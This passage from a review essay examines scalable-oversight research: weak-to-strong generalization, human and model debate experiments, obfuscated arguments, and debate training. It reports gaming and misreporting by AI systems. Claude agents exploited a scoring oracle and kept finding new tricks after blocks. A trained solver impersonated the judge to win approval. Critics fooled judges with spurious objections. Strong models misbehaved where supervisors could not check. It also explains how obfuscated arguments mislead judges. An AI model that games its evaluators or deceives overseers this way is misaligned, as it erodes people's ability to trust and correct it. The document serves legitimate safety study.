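Few people have taken up the subject full time. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* puts the number at between 2 and 20. Some of the later work is mathematical and asks when a student can be expected to beat its teacher. Under certain assumptions, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves a result of this form for tasks where the answer is a quantity:

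student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. The simplest version of this result, which uses squared error, shows why disagreeing with the teacher guarantees an improvement. It assumes that the student can represent the truth and any blend of two answers it can represent, and that it gets as close to the teacher's labels as it can. Any remaining disagreement is then due to errors the student can't reproduce, and leaving those out moves it closer to the truth.

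If the student can reproduce the teacher perfectly, the disagreement is zero and the guaranteed gain is zero too. This matches what happened when Burns and colleagues put the supervisor's opinion into the question. The worry about copying is that the guarantee depends on the student being unable to reproduce the teacher, and more capable models may copy better. For tasks with a fixed set of answers, the same paper finds that the teacher must be reasonably accurate and well calibrated, and that too much training on its labels makes the student worse.

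Yang and colleagues looked at where the student's errors fall. They studied what they call weak-to-strong deception, in which a strong model behaves as its weak supervisor expects but misbehaves in areas the supervisor can't evaluate. *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Yang and colleagues found this consistently across their experiments, and that it got worse as the gap in ability grew. "Deception" here means a pattern of behaviour, which a model could show without intending to deceive.

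PGR can miss this pattern because it is an average. Suppose a supervisor gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, a student trained on correct labels gets 900, and a student trained on the supervisor's labels gets 870. The PGR is 0.9. The second student's 30 additional errors might be scattered and harmless, or they might all be cases where it calls a dangerous program safe. A sceptic should give more weight to evidence that errors cluster where supervision is weakest than to the average.

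### Claude as a weak-to-strong researcher

The highest PGR comes from the 2026 Anthropic project in which AI agents reached 0.97 on chat preferences, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers. Wen and colleagues used nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which worked for a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. The supervisor and student were small open models with about half a billion and four billion parameters, respectively. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the humans only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones.

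One of the agents' methods reached 0.93 by first looking inside the student for a pattern that reversed when the two responses being compared swapped places, as a real preference would. The pattern didn't show which side meant "better", so the method picked the side that agreed more often with the weak labels. It then trained the student mostly on examples where the pattern and the label agreed. Finally, it adjusted the student to give confident answers that stayed consistent when the responses were swapped. Burns and colleagues had suggested consistency in 2023 as something researchers could measure without correct labels.

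The supervisor contributes fairly little here, and most of the information comes from the student, as intended. But this works only if the student already has a good idea of what people prefer, which a model trained on human writing will have. Wen and colleagues made sure that a model couldn't solve their tasks by recalling memorized training data. This rules out the crudest kind of leakage, but the student still has its general knowledge of human preferences.

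The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever scored best. Others worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see if they worked, which made both the supervisor and the student unnecessary. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and after they tried to block them, the agents found new ones.

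Transfer to new tasks is therefore more informative than the 0.97. The researchers applied two methods developed on chat preferences to mathematics and coding, changing only their settings. The best method worked on both, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on coding, where the student's untrained judgments were much worse. The trial on Claude Sonnet 4, which found no clear gain, had a similar problem because the model's preferences between responses were too weak to correct the labels. Both failures suggest that the methods work best when the student's knowledge is already easy to elicit.

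The success on two new tasks is evidence that a method can work on more than one dataset. It should make a sceptic think weak supervision is more likely to work where the student understands the subject and isn't trying to mislead anyone. It does little to answer the original objections, because nobody had made the student especially good at predicting its supervisor or trained a chatbot against the resulting reward model, and every task had answers that people could check. Anthropic has since had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks of problems such as deception and sycophancy, where Claude again had a score to improve.

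A harder version of the experiment would withhold that score, because people supervising a superhuman system would not have one. The agents would develop a method without any feedback from correct answers and submit it once, and the student would first have practised predicting its supervisor. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was very strict, about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

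## Debate between people, 2018 to 2022: results its own investigators found discouraging

Debate, unlike weak-to-strong training, is meant to improve the supervisor's judgment. When researchers began testing the idea, no AI system could argue well in ordinary language, so people played both the debaters and the judge. The researchers were sympathetic to debate, but most of their results were discouraging.

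### An assumption about judges

Debate depends on the claim by Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A refutation only helps if it convinces the person judging the debate. If judges hold on to a false belief whatever they hear, training will reward debaters for repeating it. Irving and colleagues expected that with good enough judges, only the debaters' ability would limit what debate could achieve, but they did not know whether people are good enough judges.

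Their argument that a short debate can settle a very large question came from computer science. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are in a range of a trillion numbers. She must also give a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half and gives a count for each part. After about 40 rounds, they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. However, the proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half contains the error.

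"AI safety via debate" (2018) offered little evidence about human judges. In one experiment, two programs argued about which digit an image showed by revealing six of its pixels to a third program. The judging program recognised 59.4% of digits from random pixels, and the honest debater won 88.9% of the debates. The only tests with people were informal games in which the debaters could see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge could not. The honest player usually won.

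Irving and colleagues named one sign of failure in advance. They wrote that "the model is not working" if each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end of a debate. Experimenters can measure this by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. But Irving and colleagues gave no figure for how much swinging would be too much, and a judge who settled firmly on the wrong answer would pass this test.

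### What Irving and Askell hoped to learn from people

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, called for proper experiments with human debaters. They wanted to know whether the winning strategy for a given task and judge is honest. This is harder to find out than whether honest debaters usually win, because an honest debater may beat an unpractised liar. The experimenters need a question with a known answer and a plausible wrong one, and debaters who know more than the judge. The full argument also has to be too long to present in the debate, because otherwise the debate would be unnecessary.

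Irving and Askell suspected that debate would help strong judges reach conclusions they could not have reached alone, but would worsen the biases of weak judges. They called this only an intuition.

They also wrote that a negative result would be important, and perhaps more valuable than a positive one because it would be easier to believe. They expected alignment to get harder as systems become more capable, so a method that fails now would be unlikely to work later. Finding this out now would leave time to switch methods or to slow dangerous development through policy.

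But they did not say which judges would have to be wrong, or how often, before the result counted against debate itself. They also listed many remedies, such as training the judges, selecting the best ones, using teams, restricting what debaters may say, or giving up on some kinds of question. Each is reasonable, but someone could respond to any failure by trying another remedy.

In an informal debate about theoretical computer science run by Irving and Askell, the lay judge believed the dishonest debater. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never realised. Irving and Askell let judges ask questions throughout the next debate, and every judge identified the honest side. The change makes sense, but two debates on different questions can't show that it caused the better result.

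### An error that neither side can find

At OpenAI, Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano then ran a longer series of debates between people, mostly about physics questions that are simple to state but have counterintuitive answers. They screened judges for careful reasoning and accepted only those who also got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

Dishonest debaters found many ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. When these debaters avoided precise answers, the researchers introduced a fixed structure of claims and objections. They added cross-examination to stop debaters from making an ambiguous statement and later choosing the most convenient meaning. In the experiments with people, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate had to answer the questions. With AI debaters, the questions would go to a saved copy that hadn't seen the rest of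 the debate.

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could find the error. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and found no rule that stopped the tactic.

Suppose a liar defends a false answer with an argument of 100 steps, 99 of which are correct. Both debaters know the answer is false, so they know there is a mistake, but to both of them each step looks 99% likely to be right. If there is time to examine only three steps in front of the judge, the chance that all three hold up is 97%. The judge then sees an argument that has survived every check and an opponent who insists it must be wrong somewhere.

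If an honest debater gives a 100-step argument for a true answer and the liar insists that it must be wrong somewhere, the judge sees almost exactly what they would see if the argument were obfuscated. A judge who trusts arguments that survive three checks will accept 97% of the obfuscated ones, but a judge who distrusts all such arguments will also reject the honest ones.

It may seem odd that a debater could know an argument is wrong without knowing where. Barnes and Christiano gave an example with a very large number that has factors nobody has found. A test can prove that the factors exist without revealing them. The liar says that there is no prime factor below some number X, and none above it. One of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor. In the 2018 example about counting primes, Bob could always point to the wrong half. Here he can't.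 (Barnes and Christiano did not expect this particular trick to work, since a judge might see that factoring is much harder than running the test.)

They also showed how to hide an error as deeply as one likes. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these two claims is false. If A is true, the second is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first is false and the second is true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The liar can then defend each claim in the same way, using a new statement each time. That gives four claims, each with a 25% chance of being the false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, each with a less than 0.1% chance of being false.

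In the physics debates, the dishonest debaters made substantive claims that an honest debater might also make. Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct such arguments for every physics question they had studied. They considered telling judges to distrust long arguments in which every step matters, but honest arguments often have this form too. In one honest argument, judges would often have needed to be at least 99% sure about a single step to favour the right side, and Barnes and Christiano thought judges probably couldn't be expected to be that sure.

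Barnes and Christiano concluded that their earlier hope for debate had been "overly optimistic". They had hoped debaters could use their greater understanding to pick out the few parts of a huge argument that mattered, so that a judge could trust the whole without reading it. They now thought people could trust an argument only if it was small enough for a random search to find an error, or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believed that no such argument exists for many important decisions, and that amplification probably has the same problem.

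This is one of the few cases in the dispute where people said an experiment had lowered their own hopes. In response, the investigators suggested looking for a limited class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or for ways to trust what a model has learned without checking it through debate. The experiment with French sentences that Christiano proposed the following July explores the second option.

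The evidence is weaker than its influence suggests. *Debate update* gives examples of obfuscated arguments but no count of how often they won. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes answered that this had not been tested systematically. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that playing a debate well might take too much computation. The new finding was that people could create this problem in ordinary language, apparently at will.

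### Arguments that can survive small errors

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) tried to repair the method in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They dropped the assumption of unlimited computing power, but their debaters had to write out the whole argument in a form people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this may be impossible in practice, because an argument in that form can be far too long to produce even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

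*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) kept the step-by-step structure but gave the two debaters different jobs. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator says how likely each one is to be true. The prover must then pick one estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until a person can judge what is left.

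The estimator therefore never has to find the error. In the 100-step example, it can put 99% on every step and still reject the conclusion. To win, the prover would have to say which estimate is wrong, and the prover doesn't know either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can defend itself like this without much more computing power than the prover has. (The main theorem in an early version contained a mistake, which three of the authors later corrected.)

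But the estimator can do the same to an honest 100-step argument by doubting each step a little. The honest prover wins only if the argument is stable, meaning small errors in the estimates can't overturn the conclusion. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) give the example of an argument where someone who is 90% sure of each part should be about 95% sure of the whole.

A long chain falls far short of this. If 100 independent steps are each 90% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is about 0.003%. By contrast, if there are three independent pieces of evidence, each 90% likely to hold up, and any two are enough, the chance that at least two hold up is 0.9<sup>3</sup> + 3 × 0.9<sup>2</sup> × 0.1, or about 97%.

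When the prover has no stable argument, the method rejects the claim even if it is true. False claims still lose on average, so in theory obfuscation now makes debate less useful rather than unsafe. The method also assumes that the debaters are about equally capable. Irving said in the discussion of the post that a stronger prover could make arguments the estimator couldn't defend against.

Nobody knows how often true answers have stable arguments. To find out, experimenters would need questions that the debaters can answer and the judge can't, and honest provers who try to support their answers with separate lines of evidence. The experiment would have to test whether the provers usually succeed, whether their evidence is independent enough that one wrong assumption doesn't undermine all of it, and whether judges can recognize that independence. If honest provers often knew the answer but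 could offer only a long chain of dependent steps, the method would reject many of their correct answers.

Jacob Pfau, who took part in the discussion, suggested debating whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when only the debaters can see the proof. They would have to argue from what makes a proof natural, and he was unsure what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

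Barnes was impressed by the mathematics, but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She thought the new method did not solve the examples from 2020. She was also less sure of her own result than many who cite it. She thought it plausible that her recipe doesn't work for every claim, and that honest debaters in her experiments could have done better by using more independent evidence.

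The first attempt to train models with this method failed. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, used a model with about a billion parameters in both roles, and it did not learn to argue truthfully. They blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training teaches, and think size alone doesn't explain the failure. But such a small model may be unable to construct a stable argument even where one exists, so the result is only weak evidence about the main condition. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate needs before it can support a safety case.

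### Two null results on reading comprehension

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), based mainly at New York University, tested the more basic question of whether reading an argument for each side helps people choose the right answer. They used the long QuALITY stories that later appeared in the first sandwiching experiment. Fourteen professional writers argued for right and wrong answers, with up to three quotations per argument. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times larger for a wrong answer, so they had good reason to mislead.

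The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with the story and chose between two answers. They saw either the story alone, the story with the writers' quotations, or the story with both the quotations and the arguments.

The quotations helped, but the arguments did not. Parrish and colleagues did not consider this strong evidence against debate in general. They suggested that the arguments might have failed because the writers had not responded to each other, and that a debate with several turns might be necessary.

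They then tested that explanation in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They hired writers to rebut the earlier arguments and, after a pilot, kept the best 16 of 32 judges. The judges had up to five minutes for each judgment and could decline to answer. They answered once after the first arguments and again after the rebuttals.

| What the judges saw | One-turn study | Two-turn study, before rebuttals | Two-turn study, after rebuttals |
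|---|---|---|---|
| Story only | 68.0% | – | – |
| Story and quotations | 73.3% | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 71.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |

The one-turn figures cover about half of the questions, but arguments did not help on the others either. The two-turn figures count abstentions as incorrect. When the researchers gave judges a stronger reason to abstain if unsure, accuracy after the rebuttals was 64.7% with arguments and 66.7% without. In the second study, none of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant.

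Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate does not help with reading comprehension, and may do harm when judges have little reason to abstain. They thought it might still help with other tasks, such as highly technical ones. They did well to test their first explanation with an experiment that could prove it wrong. Later work also suggests that the number of turns wasn't the problem. Samuel Arnesen and colleagues found in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) that judges did equally well after one turn and after two.

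### Was it fair to change the design?

The next experiment at New York University, reported in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), used the same kind of question, but judges saw only the excerpts of the story that the debaters chose. Judges could question the debaters, most of whom came from the university's competitive debating team. The experiment compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge has a single adviser, instead of with a judge who saw no arguments. This time debate did better, and its judges were right 84% of the time, according to Bowman's slides *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*.

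The best defence of these changes is that Irving and colleagues had proposed the main one, letting the debaters see something hidden from the judge, in 2018, before the null results. Parrish's judges could search the story themselves, and even without help they were right about two thirds of the time. Once they had good quotations, arguments may have added little. Debate is meant for questions the judge can't investigate alone, so the 2022 studies were arguably a poor test of it. Letting judges ask questions also had a precedent in Irving and Askell's trials. The researchers were also open about the failure, which they stated in the titles of both 2022 papers.

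One objection to the changes is that they set a low baseline. A judge who can't see the story can only guess, and will be right half the time, so almost any accurate quotation will help. Comparing debate with consultancy shows whether two opposing advisers are better than one unreliable adviser. That is worth knowing, and in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* Michael explains that consultancy stands in for ordinary training on human feedback. But the 2022 studies tested whether arguments improve on what people can do with the evidence in front of them, and the new design could not overturn their results. That question matters because people who oversee AI systems will often be able to inspect some of the evidence.

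A more serious objection is that the two studies asked different kinds of questions. Barnes and Christiano found their problem in physics, where a conclusion can depend on a long chain of reasoning. Michael and colleagues asked about stories and gave the judge quotations that could be trusted, which leaves a liar much less room to build such a chain. They left it to future work to test whether obfuscated arguments would become an obstacle on harder questions.

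Hiding the story was a sound correction, because it brought the experiment closer to the situation debate was designed for and had been planned before the failure. But the later success does not cancel the earlier results. Parrish's finding still holds for judges who can look things up, and the 2023 experiment hardly tested the problem of obfuscated arguments identified in 2020. Irving himself said in 2025 that the experiments since the original paper had been too underpowered to detect such arguments. Barnes wanted future studies to use well-trained judges and test whether debate gives the right answer very reliably, rather than whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. An accuracy of 84% would probably not meet that standard.

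## Debate before weaker judges, 2023 to 2026: judging and training

In debate experiments since 2023, language models have replaced people for much of the arguing and, in many studies, the judging. Most of this work measures whether a judge reaches the right verdict more often after a debate. A smaller, newer group of studies trains a model by rewarding it for winning debates, as the 2018 proposal intended, and measures whether its answers improve. A format that helps judges on average can still be useless for training, because a model in training gets many attempts to find whatever fools the judge.

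### Debates about a text the judge can't read

In the 2023 experiment in which judges were right 84% of the time, the debaters could read a story that was hidden from the judge. Early in 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues ran a similar experiment with language models as debaters. They found that as the debaters got better at winning, the judges got better at finding the truth. Julian Michael, in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, described this trend as exactly what researchers hope to see. The trend went the other way with consultancy, but Michael thought this was partly because the AI judge agreed with the consultant about 90% of the time.

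*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* addressed this later in 2024 with a judge whose confidence better matched how often it was right. The researchers also trained the debaters to win, which made the judge about four percentage points more accurate. An attempt to train debaters in 2023 had produced no significant gain.

All these results depend on hiding the text from the judges, so quotations may have helped them more than arguments did. In 2024 a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton also tested tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. According to Carro and colleagues, judges on those tasks did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered alone. Michael called the DeepMind results "a little bit disappointing".

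### When a critic helps the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Ethan Elasky and two colleagues looked for conditions under which debate helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. A strong model proposed a solution, and a second copy of that model acted as critic. The critic could agree or disagree, whereas most earlier experiments assigned each debater an answer to defend. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

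| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checks for itself, no critic | Judge checks for itself, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
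| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The gains are in points of macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the judge's performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked something out for itself.

In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic's opinion to summarize. Where debate helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected hardly any more correct ones. Approving wrong solutions is the error that matters most for training, because it teaches the model to produce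 more like them.

A single independent critique accounted for all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. These results therefore support asking for a second opinion more than they support the long exchanges of the original proposal. It seems to matter that the second opinion can disagree, since on programming, a second adviser defending its own solution did not close the gap to debate.

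Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) identified their condition from the same five pairs it explains, and they call it a hypothesis rather than an established law. Their May paper found that raw judge capability did not predict which pairs would benefit from debate. In June they rewrote *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adding a mathematics task, and they now say that debate helps when the judge is above a threshold of capability. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only an eighth of the puzzles by itself and still benefited, so the threshold would have to concern general ability rather than skill at the task.

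An experiment could separate the two explanations by pairing a capable judge with a critic no better than the judge. Debate should help in this setup if its benefit depends on the judge passing a capability threshold, but not if it depends on the critic being more capable than the judge. The experiment doesn't require a superhuman model, and anyone could publish a forecast of the result beforehand.

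### People changed their answers, and many models got worse

Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgments from people across five experiments, and more than 75,000 from models. People first chose between two statements about an unfamiliar subject, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research on them and then lost interest. They then read a debate and chose again. In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose significantly, in the statistical sense, from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who heard from only one adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

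The 16-point rise probably overstates the effect of debate. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing. If the debate had only made people forget their first answer and guess again, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50%, which is just over half of the rise. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and with groups that small, the final nine-point difference between debate and consultancy could easily be chance. When another group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, 58.4% were right, which was not significantly better than guessing.

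The best result came from combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence. These groups were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8%. This is modest evidence that debate helps people who don't know the answer, but the accuracy is well short of the reliability that Elizabeth Barnes wanted future studies to test for.

Model judges knew more to begin with and gained less. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a change that narrowly missed statistical significance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is neither too close to the debaters nor too far below them. They call this tentative because they didn't deliberately vary the gap. It also has to explain why people benefited, when they were presumably furthest below the debaters. Carro and colleagues see their results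 as a warning against training systems in which models do all the judging.

### A 51.7% success rate that is close to guessing

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400</sup>)

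Engels and colleagues rated each model separately for each role in four games, including debate, where the judge is the overseer. Each model also had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. A player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about 9% of the time.

They then fitted lines showing how skill in each role changes with general ability. On questions about popular misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In a game where one model hides a flaw in a program and another looks for it, extra ability helped the model hiding the flaw more than the one looking for it.

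From these lines, Engels and colleagues calculated how often oversight would succeed across a general gap of 400 points, allowing for a chain of models in which each oversees a slightly stronger one. They got 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games. The debate figure is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. It is also a projection from fitted lines, not a rate measured in debates.

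The slopes are the more useful finding. If they hold, better judges would help and better debaters would do no harm, as supporters of debate should hope. On one of the four sets of questions, though, the lines were mostly flat for judges too. The debaters had only been prompted, so a sceptic could reasonably ask for the same measurement with debaters trained to win.

### Is judge accuracy the right measure?

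Several of these studies score debate by how often the judge is right. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, think this is a mistake, because a judge's accuracy also depends on what the models choose to argue. In their trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to school mathematics problems more than 90% of the time. A judge that believed whatever the model answered would therefore be more than 90% accurate without doing any oversight, and would still believe the model if it began to lie.

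They propose measuring how much a model gains by telling the truth:

agent score difference = log(p<sub>true</sub>) − log(p<sub>false</sub>)

Here p<sub>true</sub> is the probability that the judge picks the true answer when the model argues for it, and p<sub>false</sub> is the probability that the judge picks the false answer when the model argues for that instead. For the judge who believes everything, both are 1 and the difference is 0. With a single adviser, if p<sub>true</sub> is 0.8 and p<sub>false</sub> is 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. In a debate where both sides speak at once, the judge reads the same two arguments whichever side the model is on. A judge who picks the true answer with probability 0.8 must therefore pick the false one with probability 0.2, and the difference is about 1.39.

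For debates of this kind, the new measure ranks results much as judge accuracy does. The dispute is mostly about what to compare debate with. In a small trial with 100 school mathematics problems, debate scored highest, and consultancy scored lower than a judge working alone. If that holds more widely, the studies in which debate beat consultancy used a weak baseline. However, the trial used otherwise honest models that were prompted to lie, and they may be less convincing than a model that has learned to lie because lying was rewarded.

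Researchers who train models with debate have another reason to look beyond judge accuracy. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about the experiment described next, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that after training they keep only the model's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so the correctness of that answer is what matters.

### Training a solver against a weaker judge

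In his late 2024 talk, Michael said experiments had shown that debate could make supervisors more accurate, but he thought they had yet to show that it could be used to train more accurate models, which was researchers' goal. He expected this to take a lot of human feedback. In August 2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, reported such a result in mathematics, without any human judges.

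Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) works like RLHF, except that a model does the rating. It is prone to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting the judge's errors while its real performance stops improving or gets worse. Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in a difficult American school competition. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept fixed during training.

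The trained model writes a solution as the solver, then reads it and writes a short critique as the critic. It can reason privately before writing in either role. The judge then rules eight times on whether the solver's final answer is correct. If six of the eight rulings favor the solver, the solver gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. In the baseline, the judge sees only the solution. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress, except in a separate run that rewarded the solver for being correct and serves as a rough ceiling.

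They detected reward hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well the judge's rulings track the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The judge approves TP correct solutions and FP wrong ones, and rejects TN wrong ones and FN correct ones. The MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose rulings are unrelated to the truth. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge approves 65 of those and 10 of the wrong ones, the MCC is 0.63. If the solver then learns to win approval more often, and the judge approves 69 correct solutions and 27 wrong ones, approvals rise from 75 to 96 while the MCC falls to 0.20.

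Something like this happened in the baseline, where the solver began inserting comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such comments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the solver's reward kept rising after its accuracy had begun to fall. With debate, the judge's MCC held up much longer, and the solver's accuracy rose to a slightly higher peak and stayed near it.

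### Where the 45% comes from

Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap. They measure this from the peak accuracy of the baseline, so the calculation is (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63), or 2.11 / 4.67. Burns and colleagues, in their weak-to-strong experiments, started from the weak supervisor's own score instead. The judge here solved 66.7% of the problems when it tried them itself, which gives quite different figures:

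| | Peak accuracy | Gap recovered, from the baseline | Gap recovered, from the judge's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge solving the problems itself | 66.7% | – | 0% |
| Training on the judge's rulings alone | 72.6% | 0% | 56% |
| Training with debate | 74.7% | 45% | 76% |
| Training on true answers | 77.3% | 100% | 100% |

On the measure Burns and colleagues used, ordinary training alone recovered more than half of the gap, and debate added another 20 percentage points. Both measures are valid, but the 45% is not directly comparable with a PGR from the weak-to-strong studies.

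The ceiling comes from a single run. A ceiling one point higher would change the 45% to 37%, and one point lower would change it to 57%. The baseline had three runs and debate had four, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate how certain the two-point advantage is. They consider it more important that accuracy stayed high with debate. Without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop training, so a developer using the baseline could easily train past the peak and end up with a much worse model.

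Slower learning may explain some of that stability. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and trained the solver on only half of each batch of examples. A solver that learns more slowly also takes longer to discover tricks. But when they matched solvers and critics from different stages of training against each other, both seemed to have stopped improving about 40% of the way through, which suggests that debate did more than delay the problem. A much longer baseline run at the same low learning rate would show how much of the stability comes from slower learning.

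Other simple remedies failed. When the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one, the solver learned to exploit the judge faster than before. Requiring short numbered steps led to a lower peak and a steeper decline. So adding just any kind of structure would not have worked as well as adding a critic.

### Does the critic have to learn?

The argument for debate assumes that both sides get better at finding each other's mistakes. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues used critics that did not learn, and the results were no better than the baseline. They concluded that training the two roles together was essential.

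Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, found otherwise in 2026 using a substitute for training that takes less compute. It had models write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then calculated what would happen if the solver and critic increasingly chose whatever scored best with a weaker judge. On programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge scored highest made the answers less accurate. Adding a critic fixed this, but choosing the critic's most effective critiques made no significant difference.

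The main analysis covered only 28 problems, and Arcadia Alignment says the analysis could not have detected a small benefit. Selecting from 50 attempts is also much weaker than training, so both groups could be right. An untrained critic may be enough until the solver learns to get around it. If an untrained critic does as well as a trained one, the successes show that criticism is useful, but they don't support the 2018 argument that competition between equal debaters favors the truth.

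### Critics that fool the judge

In early runs without a word limit, critics won almost every debate by writing long critiques that persuaded the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say the solver's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, but they also leave the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, critics will learn to fool the judge unless something restricts them.

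Even within the limits, critics picked at the wording of problems, wrote in capitals and insisted that the judge rule against the solver. In most runs, the critic had instructions to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later, because conceding earned it no reward. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the ideal critic to a highly motivated defense attorney, who argues a case regardless of guilt. They mostly don't mind if the critic lies, as long as the solver learns to give correct answers, but they admit that the critic's behaviour "does not necessarily inspire confidence".

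Another test by Kenton and colleagues casts some doubt on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They trained a critic using the true answers. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but that wasn't enough to win, and it was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or that its rulings were too noisy to learn from.

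Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues, who trained debaters with a similar design in 2026. The solver became more accurate in that study too, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in that study could already solve most of its easier problems, and they think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap it by cutting its reasoning short. That may explain the difference, but Kenton and colleagues' own critics also overwhelmed the judge until they had a word limit, so the word limit may matter as much as the problems.

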